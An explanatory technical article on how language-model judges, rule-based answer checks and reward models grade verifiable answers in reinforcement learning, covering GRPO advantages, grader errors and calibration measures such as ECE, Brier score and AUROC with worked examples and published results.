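# Calibration of AI judges and reward models on answers that can be checked

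## Judges, reward models and training on answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program or another model can check, such as mathematics with a known result, code with tests, or exam questions with an answer key. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each problem, and a grader gives each answer a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Nobody has to write example solutions or rate the answers by hand. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models are now trained with RLVR.

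The simplest grader is a short program, but in many training runs the grader is a language model, which can return a probability that an answer is right as well as a verdict of right or wrong. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 are right. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained policies with verdicts and with probabilities and found little difference on mathematics. They guessed that the judge's probabilities had been close to 0 or 1, and so almost the same as its verdicts. Whether that guess is plausible depends on what the grader receives as input and on how the training update uses its probability.

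### One problem, eight answers

A simple example is the question "How long does a train take to travel 210 kilometres at 70 kilometres an hour?", for which the answer key gives "3 hours".

Suppose the policy samples a group of eight answers. Two divide 210 by 70 and end with "3 hours". One ends with "180 minutes". Another counts the digits in 210, gets three, and ends with "3 hours". The remaining four end with "4 hours" or "140 hours". Four of the eight final answers are right, but one of those was reached by invalid reasoning.

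### Kinds of grader

An answer check is a program that extracts the final answer from the response, normalises its notation and compares it with the reference answer. For code, it runs the policy's program against tests. The comparison can be strict or lenient. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), which compares several graders, defines exact match on mathematics as character-for-character equality after normalisation, and also includes a looser check that accepts any number within 0.0001 of the reference. With either check, the reward is normally 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The answer that counted digits gets a 1 because the program compares only the final answer.

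A reference-based judge is a language model that receives the problem, the response and the reference answer. Su and colleagues prompted their judge to reply only YES or NO to whether the final answer matches the reference. Their judge received only the last step of the solution, so it too would have passed the digit-counter. The probability that the judge assigns to its verdict word can replace the verdict as the reward, which is then called a probability reward.

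A reference-free judge is given only the problem and the response. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) asked such a judge a two-option question, whether the final answer is correct, and used the adjusted probability of "correct" as the reward.

Scalar reward models also work without a reference, but they return only a score, which is not a probability. Developers usually train them on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, so that the better answer scores higher. This training depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score for the train problem would not affect it. As Agnihotri and Kapoor note, the scores therefore have meaning only within one prompt.

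A process reward model scores each step of a solution. It is the only grader here designed solely to catch the digit-counter, by giving the counting step a low score even though the final answer is right.

### With and without the reference answer

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write the two kinds of grader as functions. A reference-free grader computes R(q, r) from a question q and a response r, while a reference-based one computes R(q, gt, r), where gt is the reference answer (the "ground truth"). A judge given the reference "3 hours" has to convert units to grade a response of "180 minutes". Without the reference, it has to solve the problem itself or check the solution line by line for an error. Su and colleagues consider judging without a reference about as hard as finding the first mistake in a response. The difference hardly matters for the train problem, since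 any current judge can divide 210 by 70, but on an olympiad problem a reference-free judge needs nearly as much skill as a solver, while a reference-based judge mostly needs to read notation.

Yan and colleagues tested twelve language models as judges, first with the reference answer in the prompt and then without it. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer labelled by human annotators, so guessing would score about 50%. Without the reference, eleven of the twelve models scored between 5.6 and 19 percentage points lower. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell from 92.35% to 77.30%. The twelfth model, which has one billion parameters, scored below chance both times. Six scalar reward models, which never receive a reference, scored between 62.4% and 78.0% on an easier test that only required them to rank the right answer above the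 wrong one for the same question.

Su and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, along with a smaller model they trained on its verdicts. Both judges had the easier job of grading with a reference answer, so near-certain verdicts are more plausible for them than for a reference-free judge. This doesn't establish that their verdicts were near-certain, because a judge that is right 92% of the time can still have high or low confidence in any given verdict.

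Matching an answer to the reference is not always trivial either. Yan and colleagues found that judges rejected a correct list of values because its order differed from the key, and rejected expressions because the policy had not simplified them. *AutoVerifier* (2026) adds that equivalence can depend on unstated assumptions, such as how much rounding a question tolerates. On a harder set of 1,000 answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored only 62.4% even with the reference. That figure somewhat exaggerates the weakness, because the researchers had picked answers on which five strong judges, including this one, split three to two.

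### Why a program is often not enough

A program that compares answers with a reference costs little to run and can't be swayed by clever phrasing, but many reference answers are not in a form it can compare. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of 773,000 school mathematics questions from Chinese educational websites had single-term numerical answers that rules can verify. For college exam questions across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. Reference answers in their high-school test set averaged 54 words, often with explanation mixed in or several sub-questions answered together, compared with 1.3 words in MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

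Even short answers can be hard to check, because the policy may write a correct answer in a different form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of 0.5π and 90°. They tested three popular rule-based checks against labels from GPT-4o. More than 99% of the answers each check accepted were correct, but on average the checks rejected 14% of correct answers, and this share grew as the model writing the answers got stronger. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that one widely used check had rejected. Two language models both labelled the same 38.5% of them correct. Differences in language were the most common reason for these rejections, followed by formatting and notation.

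Some wrong rejections come from careless programming. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning by construction, so every rejection is a proven mistake. Four configurations of common checks accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Real policies do not produce these rewrites in the same proportions, so the percentages do not measure the harm done in a training run. Better code would remove most such failures, but it is harder to write code that determines whether a question about a train's journey can be answered in minutes.

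One compromise is to run the program first and consult a language model only about the answers that the program rejects. Huang and colleagues built graders of this kind, as did Xu and colleagues. Proofs and open-ended questions often have to be graded by a judge because they have no short answer for a program to compare, and developers of leading models now use judges in training for such tasks. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 was trained with a judge that follows a written rubric, which replaced scalar reward models, and its competitor Kimi K3 was trained with a judge that ranks candidate answers in a tournament. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no report from these developers on whether the judges' scores are calibrated.

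### From rewards to an update

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. It compares each answer with the rest of its group, and this saves training a second network to predict how well the policy ought to do. For n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer i is

> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

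where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the update raise the probability of the words in that answer; a negative one makes the update lower it. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), that leaves out the division:

> Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)

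They also removed a separate division by answer length, which penalizes a long wrong answer less per word than a short one.

With binary rewards, everything depends on p, the share of the group that the grader accepts. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the GRPO advantage as √((1−p)/p) for an accepted answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a rejected one. For groups of eight, that gives:

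| Accepted, out of 8 | GRPO: accepted / rejected | Dr. GRPO: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues object that the division gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because the rewards there vary little and the divisor is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, goes further and describes the formula as loudest on prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the one answer that differs from the rest in a seven-to-one group, whose advantage has a size of 2.65, compared with 1 for each answer in an even group, but it is not true of the group as a whole. Averaged over all eight answers, the size of the advantage is 0.66 in the seven-to-one group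 and 1 in the even one. Without the division, the averages are 0.22 and 0.5, so dividing narrows the gap between lopsided and even groups but does not reverse it.

The bottom row of the table holds for any kind of reward. If all eight answers earn the same reward, whether 0, 0.6 or 1, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing from the problem at that step, however good or bad the answers were. GRPO's formula would also divide zero by zero, which programmers avoid by adding a small constant to the divisor or, as Su and colleagues did, by setting the result to zero. Another variant, DAPO, drops these groups, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls them "silent".

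### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the share of wrong answers accepted and the false negative rate as the share of right answers rejected. By that definition, the 14% that Huang and colleagues report is a false negative rate, but the 38.5% in *TinyV* is not, because it is a share of the rejected answers.

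In the train example, a strict check would reject "180 minutes". The grader would then accept three answers instead of four, and the group mean would drop from 0.5 to 0.375. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantage of "180 minutes" would go from +0.5 to −0.375, so the update would discourage a correct solution. If "180 minutes" had been the only right answer in the group, all eight rewards would have been zero and the group would have contributed nothing to the update. Xu and colleagues found this problem in practice. Early in one training run, the check accepted no answers for 50% of the problems, while language models grading the same answers accepted none for 35%.

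Programs can produce false positives too. One check that Xin tested tolerates a relative error of 0.0001, so it rejects 1,001 when the answer is 1,000 but wrongly accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000.

What counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted. Most work on RLVR requires only a correct final answer, and by that standard the digit-counter earned its reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that the same answer is a false positive if the reward is supposed to track valid reasoning. Errors are also harder to define when the reward is a probability. A judge that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.7 has neither accepted nor rejected it unless someone sets a cut-off, and the training update uses the 0.7 directly, without one.

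## What it means for a judge's confidence to be calibrated

A single answer cannot show whether a probability of 0.7 was a good one, because the answer is either right or wrong and 0.7 allows for both. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers taken together, and it has to hold at every score the judge gives. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, write the condition as

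> P(answer is right | score = p) = p, for every score p that occurs

A score of 0.7 is too high if only half of the answers that receive it are right, and too low if 90% are. An overconfident judge can give high scores that are too high and low scores that are too low. For example, it might give 0.95 to a group of answers when 80% of them are right, and 0.05 to another group when 20% are right.

### Three measures

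Real judges miss the condition by some amount, and the usual measure of the miss is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins of similar score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are right:

> ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are right, and confₘ is their average score. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, use bins 0.1 wide and warn that the result depends on bin width.

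The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score sᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

> Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

A score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A judge cannot improve its expected result by exaggerating or by hedging. Suppose that a share p of some kind of answer is right, and the judge gives them all the score s. The expected squared difference is

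> p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on s, and the term before it is zero only when s equals p, so the expected score is best when s equals p. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Another is the log loss, which is −log s for a right answer and −log(1 − s) for a wrong one. Its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as s approaches 1.

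Ranking ability has its own measure, AUROC. If s⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen right answer and s⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one, then

> AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which describes another way to compute the same number. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the cut-off for acceptance falls, and AUROC is the area under it. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged.

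### Three judges, 100 answers

Suppose that a policy has written 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and three imaginary judges score them.

| Judge | Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 for the 40 right answers, 0.8 for the 60 wrong ones | 0.52 | 0.388 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 for 40 answers (32 right), 0.133 for 60 answers (8 right) | 0 | 0.133 | 0.83 |

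Judge A is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the answers that receive 0.4 are right, but its scores do not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Judge B's scores are far too high on wrong answers, and its ECE is 0.4 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.6 × |0 − 0.8| = 0.52. (Bins wide enough to hold both of its scores would give 0.44.) Yet a cut-off between 0.8 and 0.9 would separate every right answer from every wrong one. Judge C is calibrated and ranks well. Of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it scores the right answer higher in 1,664 and ties in 672. Counting each tie as half gives (1,664 + 336) / 2,400 = 0.83.

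Calibration and ranking ability are therefore separate properties, and a low ECE alone shows very little. Judge B's fault is also much easier to repair. A developer with some labelled answers could make judge B perfect by replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0. Judge A gives every answer the same score, so changing that score would not distinguish any two answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but never use it to choose between judges, because a constant score equal to the overall share of right answers has an ECE of 0.

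The Brier score reflects both properties, and Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Let wₖ be the share of answers that receive score sₖ, aₖ the share of those that are right, and ā the share of all answers that are right. Then

> Brier = Σₖ wₖ(sₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula by applying the algebra for a single score to each score, which gives (sₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). It then splits the average of the second part, aₖ(1 − aₖ), into uncertainty minus resolution. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers differs from one score to another.

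| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.388 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.388 |
| C | 0 | 0.107 | 0.24 | 0.133 |

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the split to other proper scoring rules.

Uncertainty depends only on the answers and equals the Brier score of a judge like A. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as the benchmark that a useful forecast has to beat. The benchmark changes with difficulty. It is 0.25 when half the answers are right but 0.09 when a tenth are, so a Brier score of 0.10 is good in the first case but worse than a constant guess in the second. Judge B ranks the answers perfectly but still fails the benchmark, so a judge with a poor Brier score can still be useful.

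Published research also contains an example of the opposite mistake, trusting a low calibration error. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that Gupta and Ramdas had ranked first in 2022 on calibration error alone. The method sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, which erases any differences within the bin. Averaged over seven classifiers on a set of images with 100 classes, it cut miscalibration by more than 90%, but the Brier score worsened to more than 2.5 times its former value and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Detommaso and colleagues prove that this kind of binning improves the Brier score by the calibration error it removes, but only up to a rounding error that grows with the width of the bins. In Resin's case, losing the differences within bins worsened the Brier score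 far more than better calibration improved it. A smoothed rising curve fitted to the same data improved calibration a little and preserved those differences.

### Probabilities for settled facts

A judge's probability of 0.7 can express its uncertainty about an answer that is already right or wrong. The answer "180 minutes" to the train problem is right before the judge receives it, whereas a forecaster's 70% chance of rain refers to something that has not happened yet. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the objective probability is 0 or 1 once the policy has written its answer, but note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about which it is.

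*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates two sources of uncertainty. A person who knows which program a computer runs may be unable to predict its output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, and only an observation can settle that. They may also know the input but not have worked out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, in which case more thinking will settle it. Until someone computes a distant digit of π, about 10% is a sensible probability that it is a 7. A reasoner who gives 10% to many such claims will be calibrated, even though every digit is fixed.

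A reference-free judge is uncertain mostly because it has not done the calculation. With enough computation and skill, it could solve the olympiad problem and would no longer be in doubt. A reference-based judge has less to calculate, but it may lack a fact that no calculation can supply, such as how much rounding the question writer meant to allow.

The probability describes the limits of the judge's information and computation, so judges A and C can both be calibrated even when one assigns an answer a probability of 0.4 and the other assigns the same answer 0.8. A judge that gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would also be calibrated.

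Calibration also depends on which answers the judge scores. If the policy improved until 70 of its 100 answers were right, judge A's constant confidence of 0.4 would be 0.3 too low, even though the judge had not changed. A calibration error measured on a fixed benchmark therefore may not hold for the answers a policy produces during training.

### Easy and hard problems

Averages can hide errors that cancel. Suppose that 50 of the 100 answers are to easy problems, on which the policy gets 35 right, and 50 are to hard problems, on which it gets 5 right. Judge C is equally skilled at both: it gives its high score to 80% of the right answers and to 13.3% of the wrong ones. Its record then looks like this:

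| Problems | Right among answers given 0.8 | Right among answers given 0.133 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28 of 30 (93%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Hard | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| All | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 60 (13.3%) |

The ECE is 0 over all 100 answers, but it is 0.167 on the easy problems alone and on the hard problems alone, because both scores are too low on the easy problems and too high on the hard ones. This happens because wrong answers are so common on hard problems that even the small share of them in the high-scoring group outnumbers the right answers there.

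Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies eleven models, credits the finding to work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1977. The simplest explanation it offers is regression to the mean, since difficulty changes accuracy more directly than it changes confidence. The table fits that explanation, because the policy's accuracy falls from 70% on easy problems to 10% on hard ones, while judge C's average score falls only from 0.53 to 0.27. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw something similar in training, where a judge whose scores were slightly too low on the full problem set gave an average score of 0.28 on hard problems, but only 17% of the answers were right.

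Difficulty is only one way to divide the answers. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis, yet calibrated over the two together. They aim for multicalibration, which requires the scores to match the observed accuracy within each of many overlapping groups of questions. To form the groups, they cluster similar prompts and have a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. One of their algorithms then repeatedly finds the combination of group and score with the largest error, weighted by how common it is, and adjusts those scores. Calibrating within groups requires more labelled data. Dividing 100 labelled answers among ten score bins and five levels of difficulty leaves an average of two answers in each cell, and they report that such methods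 tend to overfit.

A judge can be calibrated at every level of difficulty and still not be useful for training. A hypothetical judge D looks only at the problem, giving 0.7 to every answer to an easy problem and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one. It is calibrated on both the easy and hard halves, unlike judge C. Its Brier score over the 100 answers is 0.15 and its AUROC is 0.81, both close to judge C's. But all answers to the same problem get the same score, so within a problem its AUROC is 0.5 and every GRPO advantage is zero.

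An AUROC pooled over many problems thus mixes the ability to recognise easy problems with the ability to recognise right answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the same mixing in the correlation between a judge's scores and graded quality ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and picking its top-scored response gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given. For a judge that supplies rewards to GRPO, the AUROC within each problem is more relevant.

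### Why preference scores are not probabilities

All of these measures except AUROC assume that a score is meant as a probability of being right. The score of a scalar reward model trained on preferences is not, because its training, as described earlier, leaves the level of the scores open. The usual training objective is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores r₁ and r₂ into the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

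> P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_better − r_worse). If a model gives "3 hours" a score of 2 and "4 hours" a score of 0, the predicted probability that "3 hours" is preferred is σ(2 − 0) = 0.88, and it stays at 0.88 if both scores rise by 5. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so no number of preference pairs can distinguish them.

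The 0.88 is the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other, and both answers could be wrong. Putting a single score through σ doesn't give the probability that an answer is right either. The wrong answer "4 hours" would get 0.5 with the original scores and 0.993 with the raised ones. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied this conversion to a recent reward model, it predicted 0.90 where 47% of answers were right.

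In practice, the level of a reward model's scores carries some information about quality, even though the preference loss does not require it to. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to select the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of responses to the same prompt, which keeps every ranking within a prompt but removes much of the difference in level between prompts. For three models trained on preference pairs, this lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

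With labelled answers, a developer can fit a curve that converts such scores into probabilities, but one curve for all problems cannot remove an offset that differs from problem to problem. A model trained with log loss on individual answers marked right or wrong is not free to shift its scores this way, because adding 5 to every score before applying σ would greatly increase its loss on the wrong answers.

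### The policy's confidence in its own answers

Judge calibration concerns the score a judge gives to a policy's answer. A policy can also state how confident it is in its own answer, and methods such as reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), by Damani and colleagues, aim to calibrate that confidence. In RLCR, the policy writes an answer and the probability q that it is right, and receives the reward y − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program determines y, so no judge's confidence is involved. On a question-answering task, the policy's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after training on correctness alone, with similar accuracy. But Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that RLCR reduced accuracy on competition mathematics. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors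 for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that policies trained with RLCR remained overconfident on harder benchmarks and underconfident on an easier one.

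## How confident judges and reward models are about final answers

Researchers measure a judge's confidence in several ways, which can give different results for the same model on the same answers. When Su and colleagues guessed that their judges had been almost certain, they were referring to one of these measures, the probability of the verdict word.

### Ways to get a number out of a judge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the prompt asks for YES or NO, the probability of YES at that point can serve as the judge's confidence that the answer is right. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, take the model's raw scores a and b for the two permitted verdicts and rescale them to add up to 1:

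> P(first verdict) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Su and colleagues sample a verdict from the judge and use its probability without rescaling. The reward is P(YES) if the verdict is YES and 1 − P(NO) if it is NO. Suppose the judge gives NO a probability of 0.90, YES 0.06 and other words the remaining 0.04. If the sampled verdict is NO, the reward is 0.10, whereas P(YES) is 0.06. The two values are equal when the judge gives no probability to other words.

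One verdict can correspond to several tokens that differ in capitalization or a leading space, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the common variants. The order of the options can also bias a judge, so Agnihotri and Kapoor ask every question in both orders and average the results. Without this step, a judge whose answers they read from its verdict word lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on one benchmark.

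A simpler method is to ask the judge to state its confidence in words, for example as a number from 0 to 100. This works even when the company selling access to a model doesn't reveal its token probabilities. Another method is to run the judge repeatedly, with some randomness in its output, and count how often it reaches the same verdict. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one and can only give confidence estimates in multiples of 0.1. Both methods come from research on how sure a model is of its own answers. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) compared stated confidence with the probability of the word "True" on arithmetic problems such as 952 − 55. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) estimated probabilities from ten samples because many commercial models did not reveal them.

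A scalar reward model outputs only a score, with no verdict word or stated confidence. Developers can pass the score through the sigmoid function σ, but this has the problems described earlier.

The last method reads the judge's activations, the thousands of numbers that a model computes internally at each token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers:

> confidence = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on examples with known outcomes. Radharapu and colleagues take h from a middle layer at the judge's last token. They fit the probe on 4,000 examples to predict whether the verdict is right, using the Brier score as the training loss, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The method does not change the judge, but it needs labelled verdicts and access to the model's internals, and retraining the judge may require a new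 probe.

Some of these numbers give the probability that the judge's verdict is right, and others give the probability that the answer is right. A judge that rejects an answer with 90% confidence gives that answer a 10% chance of being right. When a judge picks the better of two answers, its confidence should be at least 50%, since a judge only 40% sure of its choice should have picked the other. Training needs a probability for each individual answer, so measurements on pairs are only indirect evidence about rewards.

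### Choosing between two answers

Radharapu and colleagues tested eight judges on pairs of answers. Six were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, a Qwen model with 32 billion, and a J1 version of each, fine-tuned for judging. The other two, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS-20B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. All eight reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and none received a reference answer.

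The main test of correctness used 12,700 pairs of responses to questions from five benchmarks: MATH, MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short programs) and IFEval (instruction following that a program can check). For the six dense judges, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 to 0.213. The share of ten samples that agreed did worse on average, with an ECE of 0.130 to 0.260, while the probes had an ECE of 0.018 to 0.075. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's ECE (0.119) was lower than that of stated confidence (0.152) but higher than that of repeated samples (0.098).

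On MATH alone, the results were:

| Judge | Pairs judged correctly | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scout | 60% | 0.251 | 0.207 | 0.065 |
| Llama 8B | 61% | 0.145 | 0.094 | 0.046 |
| Llama 70B | 69% | 0.137 | 0.122 | 0.038 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 72% | 0.124 | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 87% | 0.034 | 0.091 | 0.034 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 95% | 0.038 | 0.242 | 0.035 |
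| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.079 |
| Qwen 32B | 96% | 0.036 | 0.295 | 0.032 |

The four most accurate judges had errors below 0.04 when they stated their confidence, while the four weaker ones had errors above 0.12. A probe hardly helped the more accurate group. So high stated confidence may be reasonable on mathematics that a judge can solve, even without a reference answer.

Repeated sampling failed in a different way. Qwen 32B judged 96% of the pairs correctly but had an average calibration error of 0.295, so its samples must have agreed far too little. The Llama judges' samples tended to agree too much. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model family, but the answer format could also be the cause, because their Qwen judges scored each answer from 0 to 10 while their Llama judges named a winner.

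The probes' advantage was mostly in calibration. On JudgeBench, a harder set of 620 pairs, their AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges, against 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence. The probes improved AUROC by 0.06 for Llama 8B and by no more than 0.02 for any other judge, so they helped little in deciding which verdicts to trust. Measures based on the probabilities of the judge's output words did worse still. Maximum probability, for example, had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.51 for five of the seven judges, which is no better than chance. Perhaps a judge that has just argued for a verdict gives it high probability whether or not the argument was sound.

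### Why easy questions flatter an overconfident judge

The ranking of methods reversed on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 mostly easy pairs, where stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe for all eight judges. The J1 Llama 8B judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007, which looks like near-perfect calibration, but the same judge had an ECE of 0.30 on code.

The figures in Radharapu and colleagues suggest an explanation. If a judge's confidence is too high at every level, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding the ECE to the accuracy then gives the average confidence:

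| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, stated | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| IFEval | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| JudgeBench | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| GPQA | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| MATH | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| RewardBench | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The judge's accuracy varied by 30 percentage points, but its confidence stayed at roughly 0.8. On RewardBench, its accuracy happened to be about that high. A judge that always reported 85% confidence would have been calibrated just as well on RewardBench and just as badly on code.

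Probes, by contrast, are underconfident. This judge's probe was trained on data on which the judge was right about 60% of the time, and its ECE on RewardBench was 0.190. If its scores were too low throughout, they averaged about 0.65, close to the judge's accuracy on the training data. Radharapu and colleagues call the probes conservative and consider this an advantage where false positives are especially harmful. The low scores may simply reflect the difficulty of the training data. Calibration also depends on the loss function. Fitting the 70B Llama's probe with log loss instead of the Brier score cut its ECE on RewardBench from 0.120 to 0.065, but raised it on the correctness pairs from 0.037 to 0.150.

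### Near-certain verdicts that are often wrong

Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence, repeated samples and verdict-word probabilities as measures of judges' confidence on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. Each pair contains one objectively correct answer and one subtly wrong one, though they asked the judges which output is "better", as in a preference judgment. They report that most of their 14 judges were overconfident.

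Some of their figures are hard to interpret. The ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.118 to 0.742, but the judge with the highest ECE, Mistral-Nemo, chose correctly only 20% of the time, when chance is 50%. Three others scored 42% or less, and the paper does not explain these low scores. A difference in procedure seems likely, since Llama-3.3-70B scored 42% here while the 70B Llama judge of Radharapu and colleagues scored 64% on JudgeBench. An accuracy of 20% also forces a large calibration error, because confidence in a choice between two options should be at least 0.5. The eight judges that scored above 50% had ECEs between 0.12 and 0.33, which is still poor.

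The verdict-word results are the most relevant to training with probability rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 63% of the pairs correctly, and its verdict-word probabilities had an ECE of 0.345. Adding the two, as before, gives an average probability of about 0.98 for its chosen verdict. Its Brier score of 0.346 supports this estimate, since a judge that was certain every time and wrong in 36.6% of cases would score 0.366. The same addition gives an average of about 0.99 for DeepSeek-V3, which was right 48% of the time. Stated confidence was less extreme for both models.

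DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was an exception. It judged 78% of the pairs correctly, and its verdict-word probabilities had an ECE of only 0.068. When Qwen3-235B was given the verdicts and explanations of several models and made the final decision, its ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064 and its accuracy rose from 77% to 86%.

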